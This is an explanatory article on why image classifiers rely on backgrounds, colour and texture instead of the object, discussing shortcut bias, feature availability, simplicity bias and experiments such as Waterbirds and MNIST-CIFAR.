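# Feature availability and simplicity bias in image classifiers: why networks rely on backgrounds, colour and texture when the object would serve better

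## What does it mean for a network to rely on one feature rather than another?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose a researcher trains one to tell water birds from land birds, using photographs in which nearly all the water birds appear over water and nearly all the land birds appear among trees. The classifier learns to label new photographs of the same kind almost without error. Then the researcher shows it a gull in front of a bamboo forest, and it returns "land bird". Training has given the forest more influence on the output than the gull, although the correct label depends only on the gull.

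Failures of this kind are common. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from. The availability hypothesis offers a partial explanation. Under this hypothesis, how much a network relies on a property of an image depends on both how easily the network can extract that property and how well the property predicts the label.

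### How a classifier learns

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strengths of red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers to produce a score for each label. Each layer multiplies, adds and transforms the numbers from the layer before. The multipliers are called weights, and a network often has millions of them. Most networks in this field are convolutional, meaning their layers slide small filters across the picture and respond to local patterns such as an edge or a patch of colour.

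Training sets the network's weights by gradient descent. The network computes scores for a batch of pictures, and a formula called the loss measures, as a single number, how far those scores are from the correct labels. Calculus gives the direction in which to change each weight to lower the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in its direction, then repeats the process with the next batch. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used batches of 128 pictures and went through a training set of 4,795 pictures 300 times, or about 11,000 steps.

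The loss does not depend on why a network gives an answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey by Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), makes this point with the same birds, where the network receives images and labels but no definition of a water bird. The network can therefore come to base its answers on any property of the image that lowers the loss. A feature is a property of the image that can carry information about the label, such as the outline of a bill or the blue of the background.

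### The Waterbirds dataset

Nobody knows exactly how often each feature agrees with the label in ordinary photographs, so Sagawa and colleagues made their own pictures. They used the pixel-by-pixel masks in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection to cut out each bird, then pasted it onto a background from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards and grebes. Every other species counts as a landbird.

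In the training set, 95% of each kind appears on the matching background and 5% on the other. The test set splits each kind evenly between the two backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting numbers.

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

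The bird here is the core feature, which defines the label and which the network is meant to use. The background is a non-core feature, which goes with the label in the training data but doesn't define it. This distinction depends on what the classifier is for. As Steinmann and colleagues point out, someone who wanted to sort the pictures by habitat would treat the background as relevant and the bird as a distraction. Real water birds also spend time near water, so the link between bird and background is not just an artefact of the pasting.

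Predictivity is the probability that a feature, taken alone, indicates the right label in the training data. Classifying by background alone would give the right label for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, so the background has a predictivity of 0.95. The bird has a predictivity of 1 because the label comes from the species. On the test images, classifying by background alone would be no more accurate than chance.

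Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, that had already been trained on another image collection. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The average is high because it weights the groups by their share of the training set, where the two mismatched groups together make up 5%. A network could misclassify every mismatched picture and still average 95%.

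The 60% is still only a rough gauge of dependence on the background. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, so a network that leans towards the more common label will also fail on waterbirds over land, even if it ignores the background. It also has little chance to learn what waterbirds over land look like from only 56 examples. For this reason, later experimenters often use equal numbers of the two kinds of bird, or set the proportions themselves.

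### Telling two features apart

Geirhos and colleagues use a small experiment to show why an ordinary test set cannot show which feature a network uses. They trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it could have done so by using shape, position or even the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. When the experimenters moved the objects, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, showing that the network had relied on position.

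The remedy is to test on images in which the features disagree. An image is congruent if its core and non-core features indicate the same label, as with a waterbird on water, and incongruent if they indicate different labels. A classifier that used only the background would get every congruent Waterbirds image right and every incongruent one wrong, while one that used the bird would get both kinds right. Real networks fall between these extremes. The gap between a network's accuracy on congruent images and its accuracy on incongruent ones shows how far its decisions depend on one feature rather than the other, which is all researchers mean when they write that a network "relies on" or "prefers" a feature.

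A picture presents a cue conflict when its features point to different labels. The best-known examples come from Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. One image combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and a standard ResNet-50 gives "Indian elephant" as its top answer, at 63.9%. The quality of such a test depends on its cues being balanced. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the texture in these composite images covers more of the picture and carries traces of colour and local shape, so the test does not isolate texture.

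Another way to test reliance is to break the link between one feature and the label while leaving the other feature intact. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) does this by replacing a feature's value in each test example with the value from another example drawn at random. The network depended entirely on that feature if accuracy on a two-label task drops to 50%, and ignored it if accuracy doesn't change.

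A network can also represent a feature without relying on it, so finding a feature inside a network does not show that the network's answers depend on it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to classify pictures by one property, such as shape, and then tested whether a simple decoder could read other properties, such as colour, from the networks' internal activity. The decoder could often do this well above chance, even though those properties were useless for the task.

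### How much reliance is too much?

Using the background can help a classifier make fewer errors. If fog hides half the bird, for example, the lake behind it can help identify it. Calling a network's reliance on the background excessive therefore requires a baseline. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses the statistically optimal classifier, which is the rule that makes the fewest errors possible given how the features and labels are related. It defines shortcut bias as the network's reliance on a non-core feature, such as the background, minus the optimal classifier's reliance on that feature.

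Suppose the bird indicates the right label in 99% of pictures and the background does so in 95%, and that their errors are independent. In 10,000 pictures, the two will disagree about 590 times. The bird will be right in about 495 of those cases and the background in about 95. With nothing else to go on, the ideal rule is to follow the bird in every conflict, even though the background is right 95% of the time overall. A network that follows the background in a large share of conflicts is therefore relying on it more than its accuracy justifies.

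The yardstick also gives a stricter meaning to the word "shortcut", which many authors use loosely alongside "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behaviour" (after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading people's faces). A shortcut is a non-core feature that the network comes to rely on and that is more available, but no more predictive, than the core feature. A feature is therefore a shortcut only relative to another feature the network could have used. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) bases its definition on the same comparison and looks for evidence in samples where the two features conflict.

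### Why predictivity cannot be the whole explanation

When two features conflict, a network sometimes follows the less reliable one, and it can consistently favour one of two equally reliable features. Training therefore does not select features by reliability alone.

When two features predict the label equally well, the labels give a network no reason to prefer either. One experiment in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) creates this situation in Waterbirds by dropping the 240 training images in which bird and background are mismatched, so that both predict the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen studied such ties with drawings of coloured, textured shapes. The trained networks represented colour far more strongly than shape when those two always went together, and shape more strongly than texture when those two did. The order was the same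 in two very different network designs. It also matched the ranking of how well a decoder could read the three properties from the networks before training, which suggests that the preference was there from the start. The experiment measured what the networks represented, so on its own it doesn't show which feature they used to make decisions.

To study decisions, the same researchers used strings of ones and zeros that contained an easy feature and a hard one. The hard feature had a predictivity of 0.9, but the network already relied more on the easy one when that feature's predictivity was only 0.8, so it was less accurate than it could have been. Shah and colleagues report a starker case, also with artificial data, in which networks followed a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored more complicated ones that were right every time. They give the example of telling white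 swans from bears. A classifier that uses only colour will do well except on polar bears, while one that uses shape could be nearly perfect.

These demonstrations show that predictivity alone does not determine which feature a network relies on. However, the experimenters designed the data to bring out the effect, so the results do not establish how large it is in photographs.

### Simplicity and availability

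An older explanation for why a network relies on one feature rather than another is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions of the input when more complex ones would also fit. A function here is the whole rule that leads from pixels to label. The rule "mostly blue and grey means water bird" is shorter than one that finds the bird, traces its bill and feet, and compares them with those of a few hundred species. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains the waterbird failure this way. The same tendency often helps, because a simple rule that fits the data is less likely to reflect accidents of the training set.

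Researchers haven't agreed on what "simple" means. Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the labels, while Marty and colleagues use the number of bits needed to write the function down. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) lists other researchers' definitions, including the number of parameters a model needs to learn the function and how slowly the function varies. He describes availability as a way to avoid the dispute.

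Availability is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with a thought experiment in which the pixels of every picture are shuffled in the same fixed way. Anyone who knew the order could undo the shuffle, so no information is lost and every feature predicts the label exactly as well as before. But the bird's outline is now very hard to recover. The overall mix of colours is unchanged, so a network that relied on the blue of the lake would lose little.

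The two answers differ because simplicity is a property of the function the network learns, whereas availability is how easily the network can extract a feature from the input. Hermann and colleagues separated the two using images that each contain a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape indicating the label. A rule based on the circle's colour is as simple as one based on the square's. Enlarging the circle leaves the rules equally simple, but the circle then fills more pixels, and the network's answers shift towards the label indicated by the circle's colour.

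Size, colour, freedom from noise and spatial frequency are among the properties that might make a feature more available. Spatial frequency describes how fast brightness or colour varies across an image. It is usually measured in cycles per image, where one cycle is a full change from light to dark and back. A sky that pales gradually towards the horizon consists of low frequencies, while the barbs of a feather need high ones. A filter that removes everything above two cycles per image turns a forest into a few soft green smears. It also removes the bird's finer markings but keeps the difference between a blue scene and a green one.

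Except in specially made pictures, simplicity and availability tend to go together, and Paren expects the various measures to be highly correlated in practice. Fel and colleagues come close to treating the two as one. They took 10,000 patterns of internal activity from a ResNet-50 and scored each by how early in the network's layers a simple decoder could read it. Detectors for the colours of grass and sky scored as simple, and detectors for ears and other structured parts as complex. The simple ones tended to matter more to the network's decisions. But important patterns also became readable at earlier layers as training went on, so part of the ease they measured may result from the network's reliance on a pattern rather than cause it.

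Availability risks the same circularity. In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues found that networks relied on Waterbirds backgrounds more than the optimal classifier would, and inferred that the background was more available than the bird. If that were the only evidence, "available" would just mean "relied on" and would explain nothing. Availability can explain reliance only if researchers can set or measure it independently of how the trained network uses the feature.

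## How can availability be measured apart from predictivity?

Researchers can control how easily a network extracts a feature by building the input from scratch. Hermann and colleagues use a data generator that turns two numbers into an input for the network. They first fix how well each number predicts the label. Then they vary how the generator encodes each number in the input, which makes the number easier or harder to extract without changing how well it predicts the label.

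### Drawing the two features

Half the examples have the label y = +1 and half have y = −1. For each example, the generator draws a number z_c for the core feature and a number z_s for the feature that may become a shortcut. Each comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The means are μ_c and μ_s for the label +1, and −μ_c and −μ_s for the label −1. A positive number is therefore evidence for +1, and a negative number is evidence for −1.

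The predictivity ρ of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label, and it depends only on the mean μ:

ρ = (1 + erf(μ/√2)) / 2

The error function, erf, is a standard way of writing areas under a bell curve. The right-hand side is the share of a bell curve centred on μ that lies above zero. A mean of μ = 0 gives a predictivity of ρ = 0.5, no better than chance. A predictivity of 0.85 needs a mean of about 1.04, and 0.9 needs about 1.28.

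The two numbers are also correlated within each label, at 0.6 in the main experiments. An example with an unusually low z_c for its label tends to have an unusually low z_s too. The features therefore tend to mislead on the same examples, as when fog blurs both a bird and the lake behind it.

### Amplification and nesting

The network never receives z_c and z_s themselves. It receives 100 numbers, and each feature is spread over all of them. For each feature the generator picks a random direction w of length 1 in 100-dimensional space and computes

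e = α × z × w

The multiplier α is the feature's amplification. Doubling it doubles the feature's contribution to the input. In a picture, this corresponds to a feature appearing in more places or taking a wider range of values. The generator then adds the two features' contributions, x = e_s + e_c, so each of the 100 input numbers combines both features.

Amplifying a feature doesn't change its predictivity, because multiplying a number by a positive factor never changes its sign. It doesn't hide the weaker feature either. Two random directions in 100 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a classifier that knew the directions and multipliers could measure the input along each direction and divide out the multiplier. This works because the generator adds no noise after mixing. Such noise would obscure a strongly amplified feature less, so amplification would change how much a classifier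 could learn from it. The generator therefore separates availability from predictivity exactly, but the separation is only approximate in photographs, which contain noise.

Nesting, written η, is the number of layers of a random network that a feature passes through before the generator adds it to the other feature. Each layer mixes the feature's 100 numbers using random weights, then applies tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number to between −1 and +1. With η = 0 the feature is unchanged. Each layer makes the information harder to recover without destroying it, as with the shuffled pixels of Fel and colleagues, because a classifier has to undo the mixing and squeezing.

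### What the ideal classifier does

Shortcut bias compares a network with the statistically optimal classifier, which here computes a weighted sum of z_s and z_c and outputs +1 if the sum is positive. Linear discriminant analysis gives weights proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c for the shortcut and μ_c − 0.6μ_s for the core feature, where 0.6 is the correlation.

When both predictivities are 0.9, the weights are equal. If the shortcut's predictivity drops to 0.85, the weights become 0.27 for the shortcut and 0.66 for the core feature. The rule with these weights is right about 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone. The shortcut adds so little because most of its information is already in the core feature. If its predictivity were about 0.78, it would add nothing.

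The training data contain evidence for this ranking. In a set of 3,200 examples where the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the two features disagree about 480 times. The core feature is right in about 320 of these cases and the shortcut in about 160. A network that relies on the shortcut therefore does so despite several hundred examples that contradict it.

Amplification does not affect the ideal rule, since a smaller weight offsets a larger multiplier. In the amplification experiments, Hermann and colleagues fitted the rule to the same 100-number inputs that they gave the network.

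### Scoring reliance

To find out which feature a trained network follows, Hermann and colleagues give it 900 probes. They take 30 evenly spaced values of z_s, from −3μ_s to +3μ_s, and combine each with 30 values of z_c chosen in the same way. A quarter of the probes fall into each combination of signs, so the features conflict in half of them. The score is

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| )

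where n is the number of probes and ŷ is the network's answer to each. The first sum measures how closely the answers follow the sign of the shortcut, and the second how closely they follow the sign of the core feature.

The paper gives the range of this score as −1 to +1, which holds if ŷ is 0 or 1. If ŷ were −1 or +1, as the labels are, the score would run from −2 to +2. When ŷ is 0 or 1, a classifier that uses only the shortcut returns 1 for the 450 probes with a positive z_s and 0 for the rest, so the first sum is 450. Half of those 450 probes have a positive z_c and half have a negative one, so the second sum is 0. Reliance is therefore (2/900) × 450, or +1.

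| Classifier | Sum for the shortcut | Sum for the core feature | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 450 | 0 | +1 |
| Core feature only | 0 | 450 | −1 |
| Even mixture | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| Ideal rule, shortcut predictivity 0.85 | about 74 | about 376 | about −0.67 |

For any classifier that answers correctly when the features agree and treats the two labels alike, the score equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of conflicting probes on which the classifier follows the shortcut. The ideal rule in the last row follows the shortcut in about 16% of conflicts, those where z_s is far from zero and z_c is close to it.

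Shortcut bias is then a subtraction:

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

Hermann and colleagues say the bias also ranges from −1 to +1, but it is the difference between two scores that each have that range, so it can fall outside it. For example, if the ideal rule scores −0.67, a network that used only the shortcut would score +1 and have a bias of 1.67.

A network can also have a positive bias without favouring the shortcut overall. One trained network in the paper has a bias of 0.53, so it followed the shortcut in about 26 more of every 100 conflicts than the ideal rule would. If the shortcut's predictivity were 0.85, a network with that bias would have a reliance of −0.14. It would follow the core feature in slightly more than half of conflicts, but far less often than the ideal rule would.

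When the features have predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, they disagree in about 15% of training examples but in half the probes, and some probes lie at extremes that training examples rarely reach. The score therefore depends partly on how the network extends its rule to unfamiliar inputs.

### What amplification and nesting do to networks

The standard network in these experiments has eight layers of 128 ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Hermann and colleagues trained it on 3,200 examples for 100 passes in batches of 64, a total of 5,000 steps. They held the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 while varying the shortcut's predictivity and the ratio of the two amplifications. They averaged the bias over 10 runs for each setting.

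When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. The ideal rule weights two equally predictive features equally, so the labels cannot explain the preference. When the shortcut's predictivity was lower, large enough amplification still produced a shortcut bias. The pattern held when the researchers changed the correlation from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8.

Adding layers increased the bias on the same data, which had an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85.

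They also replaced the ReLU units with tanh units and with linear ones, which pass on their input unchanged. In networks of depth 2, with matched predictivities and a ratio of 32, the ReLU and tanh networks were both more biased than the linear networks. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks of the same size had little.

However many layers it has, a linear network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. The networks here were trained on squared error, and for two labels the weighted sum with the smallest squared error points in the same direction as the one that discriminant analysis finds. A linear network that trains to the end therefore arrives at the ideal rule, which makes the linear result less surprising. The comparison still shows that amplification alone need not prevent gradient descent from reaching that rule. The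 same researchers offer a mathematical account of why nonlinear units change this, using an approximation for very wide networks.

The nesting experiment sets amplification to 0.1 for both features and passes only the core feature through extra random layers. Here too the networks were biased towards the feature that was easier to recover, averaged over three runs. The baseline needs more caution, however. A linear rule cannot undo nesting, so Hermann and colleagues fitted the ideal classifier to z_s and z_c directly, whereas the network had to extract the core feature from the input using 3,200 examples. A network that could not learn the nested feature would therefore score a large bias even though the easier feature was the only one it could use. Training the same network on the nested feature alone would show whether it ignores that feature or cannot learn it.

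### Is the hypothesis true by definition?

Hermann and colleagues introduce availability as the factors that make a network likely to use a feature "more so than a purely statistical account would predict". If this is taken as a definition, no experiment could count against the availability hypothesis, because whichever feature a network relied on too much, the lake or the bird, would count as the more available one.

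The paper then ties availability to ease of extraction instead. In the generator, researchers choose the properties meant to affect that ease, α and η, before training, and neither appears in the formula for reliance. The claim therefore becomes a prediction about a particular change to the input, and it could fail. For example, it could predict that multiplying the traces of the shortcut by 64 will make the network follow the shortcut in more conflicts than the ideal rule does. This prediction very nearly fails for linear networks.

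The wording could still reintroduce the circularity. Hermann and colleagues describe α and η as "hypothesized availability (hereafter, simply availability)". Once they drop "hypothesized", a finding about amplified features reads as a finding about available ones. The experiments show that nonlinear networks favour amplified and un-nested features. It is reasonable to infer that amplification works by making a feature easier to extract, but the reliance scores do not test this.

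A defender of the hypothesis might say that linear networks have no bias because amplification doesn't make a feature more available to them. This argument is circular again if the lack of bias is the only evidence for it. It would be more straightforward to accept that availability depends on the network as well as the input, and to measure it separately for each kind of network.

The photographs raise a similar problem. Hermann and colleagues altered the size, colour and noise of Waterbirds images as "hypothesized types of availability". Each type can be tested separately, but if one failed, researchers would drop it from the list of properties that make a feature available and keep the general hypothesis. The results are therefore more direct evidence about particular properties, such as size or colour, than about availability itself.

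### Measuring ease of extraction separately

Paren calls availability "much harder to uniquely define mathematically" than predictivity, so he uses a task whose difficulty is already well understood. Each of his features is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings are harder because there are more ways to choose the hidden half, 70 for a string of 8 bits and 12,870 for one of 16. He controls predictivity separately by having the generator give the wrong label in a set share of examples.

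Paren also trains networks on one feature at a time, which is the control the nesting experiment needs. A plain fully connected network reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 training examples, and up to 22 bits from ten times as many. Results like these show how hard a feature is for a given network to learn from a given amount of data when no other feature competes with it.

Researchers can't set how easily a network extracts features that nobody designed, so they have to measure it. Hermann and Lampinen ranked colour, shape and texture using untrained networks, so their ranking is independent, as it should be, of which features a network relies on after training.

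Fel and colleagues score a feature's complexity by measuring how much information about it a linear decoder can extract from each layer, averaging over all layers, and subtracting the average from one. The formula does not use the label, so the score is separate from predictivity. But the score comes from a network already trained on the labels, so the network's reliance on the feature may have influenced it.

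Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, compute a kernel-based availability score from a network's gradients. The score has a related weakness, because they chose the shortcut labels for Waterbirds by inspecting a network's predictions on the test set.

### A definition from evolutionary game theory

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* proposes a precise mathematical definition of shortcut features. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies populations in which successful strategies spread, and treats each training example as a player that pulls the network's weights towards one feature or another. The definition itself needs only a trained network and pairs of images.

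Take the birds as an illustration. To compare the background with the bird, collect every pair of images that differ in background but show the same kind of bird, and every pair that differ in bird but share a background. For each pair, write 1 if the network gives both images the same label and 0 if it does not. Then subtract 1 if the true labels are the same. The average over the first set of pairs is S_background, and the average over the second is S_bird. The background is a shortcut relative to the bird if S_background is less than S_bird, and the amount of shortcut bias is

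bias = (S_bird − S_background) / 2

A classifier that uses only the background gives different labels to a gull over water and a gull in a forest, so S_background is −1. It gives the same label to a gull and a sparrow that are both over water, so S_bird is +1 and the bias is 1. A classifier that uses only the bird scores 0 on both sets of pairs and has no bias.

This definition compares the network's answers with the true labels rather than with an ideal classifier's answers. It also requires the core feature to match the label perfectly, whereas Hermann and colleagues' generator allows one that is right 90% of the time. If fog hid some of the birds, even the best possible classifier would make mistakes, and those mistakes could count towards its shortcut bias.

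Two theorems follow. The first is that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to another feature, because it can never satisfy the inequality that defines a shortcut. Two images that differ in the core feature always have different labels, so the average for those pairs is at least 0. Two images that share the core feature always have the same label, so the average for those pairs is at most 0.

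The second theorem is that any network with an accuracy above 0 and below 1 has a shortcut relative to the core feature. The proof constructs a shortcut feature from the network's own answers, defined as which of the two labels the network gives an image. Whenever the network makes a mistake, it has relied on this feature instead of the core feature. A classifier that fails only on a few blurred photographs would therefore have a shortcut, although the shortcut might not correspond to anything identifiable in the pictures.

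The circularity objection applies directly to this definition. The paper states that a shortcut should be easy to learn, but no term in its formula measures ease. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends entirely on what the trained network does. Like the formula of Hermann and colleagues, the definition can be used to score reliance, but it cannot explain why a network came to rely on one feature rather than another.

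The paper's explanation is based on the share of the variation in pixel values that each feature accounts for, which can be computed before training. Its example is a version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit is below 5. The colour, red or green, matches the label in 90% of the images. Colour accounts for 25.43% of the pixel variation and the digit group for 16.61%. The network learned the colour quickly at the start of training and the digits only later, as the paper's theory of early training predicts.

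However, the comparison does not separate this property from predictivity. Because colour matches the label so often, the average image of a low digit is 90% one colour and 10% the other, and the reverse is true for high digits. The gap between these two averages is at least 80% of the gap between the average red image and the average green one, even if the digits have the same average shape. Variation grows with the square of the gap, so colour alone would give the digit group 64% of 25.43%, or about 16.3%. Nearly all of the digit group's 16.61% could therefore come from colour. Computing both shares on images with randomly assigned colours would remove the overlap.

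## Do networks choose a simpler feature over a more reliable one?

In some experiments, networks do choose a simpler feature over a more reliable one, though most of the evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers build inputs with obvious features, such as two pictures joined together, because the field has no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

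### Linear decodability

One way to measure how easily a network can extract a feature is to test how well a linear decoder can predict that feature from the network's activity. The researcher freezes the network, shows it pictures and records the activity at one layer as a list of numbers for each picture. The decoder, a single layer of weights, then learns to identify the feature, such as an object's colour, from those numbers. Because the decoder can only compute weighted sums, it succeeds only if the network already represents the information in a simple form. If it fails, the information may still be there in a more complex form.

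Hermann and Lampinen used this test to rank colour, shape and texture. Their drawings combined ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, with 100 versions of each combination. They tested ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Even when AlexNet's weights were still random, a decoder could identify colour perfectly from its last convolutional layer, shape less well and texture worst. A likely reason is that even a random filter responds differently to red and blue, while shape depends on the arrangement of many parts of the picture.

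When two of these properties both predicted the label perfectly, training preserved this order. The decoders learned from pictures in which the properties varied independently, so a decoder for shape could not succeed by using colour. Training could even make the less favoured property harder to decode. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, shape became harder to decode at two of the three AlexNet layers tested.

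The results were different when one property determined the label and another was only correlated with it. The reliable property always became easier to read or stayed at the maximum, while the other usually stayed the same or became harder to read. In these drawings, ease of extraction decided which property the network favoured when both were equally reliable, but there was no sign that it outweighed a difference in reliability.

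### An easy feature against a more reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen used 32-bit strings to compare the effects of a feature's ease and its reliability. The first 16 bits carried the easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried the hard feature, the exclusive or (XOR) of two of those bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

| First bit | Second bit | XOR |
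|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither bit alone predicts the XOR. If the first bit is 1, the XOR is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. No weighted sum of the two bits works either. Suppose a rule multiplies the first bit by a and the second by b, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold t. To get the top row right, t must be at least 0. To get the middle rows right, a and b must each be greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the rule outputs 1 in the bottom row, where the XOR is 0. A network therefore needs at least one nonlinear hidden layer to compute XOR.

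The researchers trained a small fully connected network on 256 such strings, keeping the hard feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varying the easy feature's from 0.5 to 1. To measure reliance on one feature, they tested the network on strings in which the other feature carried no information about the label.

When the easy feature had low predictivity, the network relied on the hard one, so it could learn XOR from 256 examples. At an easy-feature predictivity of 0.8, the network already relied more on the easy feature. At that level, the two features should disagree in about 67 of the 256 training strings, with the hard feature right in about 46 of them. The training data thus contained evidence that the hard feature was more reliable, although the sample was small.

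Here too, the network came to prefer the feature that was easier to decode before training. A decoder could read the easy feature from the untrained network about 75% of the time, but could not read the hard one above chance. When the easy feature's predictivity was only 0.65, the network learned it first, then relied on it less as it learned the XOR. An early preference for the easy feature can therefore fade if that feature is unreliable enough.

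### Why easy features dominate a network's activity

A network may also represent an easy feature more strongly than a hard one when it has to use both. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even. The network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs.

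The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the network's activity each feature accounted for. The easy feature accounted for far more, and its share kept growing while the network learned the hard one. When they plotted the inputs along the two main directions of variation, the inputs fell into two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR by checking that at least one bit is 1 but not both, or by detecting 0–1 and 1–0 separately. These methods produce different patterns of activity, so a measure that counts only activity related to the final answer misses some of the activity devoted to the hard feature. Training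 the hard feature first and also counting all activity related to its four bits closed the gap.

The network needed both features equally for its two outputs, yet one dominated its activity, so a feature's stronger representation is limited evidence that the network relies on it more. Lampinen and colleagues also found that some combinations of task, network design and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) could reverse the bias.

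### When the simple feature is less reliable

In the starker case that Shah and colleagues report, each example consisted of 50 numbers. The simple feature was the sign of one number, which gave the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 gave the label perfectly, but by a more complicated rule. Each of these numbers had possible values in seven bands with alternating labels, so a classifier needed six cut-off points to separate them.

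The researchers trained fully connected networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples and tried 180 combinations of training settings for each size. The best networks of each size classified 94.0% to 94.9% of new examples correctly. When the researchers shuffled the noisy feature across examples, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the networks were not using the 49 perfect banded features. Networks of the same sizes learned the banded features and reached about 100% accuracy when the training data did not include the noisy feature.

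Accuracy on the training examples was at least 98.4%, above the 95% that the noisy feature alone could provide. The networks had evidently memorised many of the exceptions to that feature individually, even though any one of the 49 other features would have been enough to classify them all correctly.

### Digits joined to photographs

Shah and colleagues tested the same idea on images by building a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR. Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST on top and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 underneath. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck, so each half indicates the label.

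They trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images, then shuffled either the photographs or the digits across the test images. Shuffling the photographs left the networks' score at a perfect 1.00, while shuffling the digits lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The result held for two other pairings of digits and photographs. The networks were also no less confident when the photograph contradicted the digit.

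The networks could have learned from the photographs, since one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The digits allowed almost perfect accuracy, so the two halves were not quite equal in practice. The networks lost no training accuracy by ignoring the photographs. MNIST-CIFAR therefore shows how completely a network can neglect a second useful feature, whereas in the noisy-number experiment a network chose the less reliable feature.

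Later work has repeated the result. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on joined images using the labels of the photographs. About 99% of its test answers were correct when scored against the digits instead. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the test with a four-layer fully connected network. Swapping the digits between classes made it misclassify nearly every image, while swapping the photographs changed nothing. He also proposes a training method that makes later networks use the photographs. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) still describes MNIST-CIFAR as the standard test of simplicity bias.

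Paren extended the comparison to harder functions related to XOR that involve more bits. He found that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, handled noisy features well but had trouble learning complex ones, even when those were highly predictive and data were plentiful. Plain fully connected networks showed the opposite pattern. But his transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the difference may not come from the architecture alone.

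### Adversarial changes

An adversarial change is a small, deliberate alteration to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Shah and colleagues argue that relying on one simple feature makes such changes easier to find. An attacker would have to alter both halves of an MNIST-CIFAR image to fool a network that used both, but only the digit to fool a network that uses the digit alone.

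They tested this by searching for a single small change that would fool the network DenseNet121 on images in general. In the change they found, 99.3% of the strength was in the digit half. This fits their argument, but they only conjecture that it extends to ordinary photographs.

They also tried adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. This raised three networks' accuracy on altered images from almost zero to between 98% and 99%, but according to the paper the networks still ignored the photographs. The table behind this last claim seems to contain a mistake. It lists accuracies of about 50% after shuffling the photographs, which would mean that the networks depended on them. It does this even for ordinary networks, which the paper shows elsewhere ignore the photographs. The column probably reports results after shuffling the digits.

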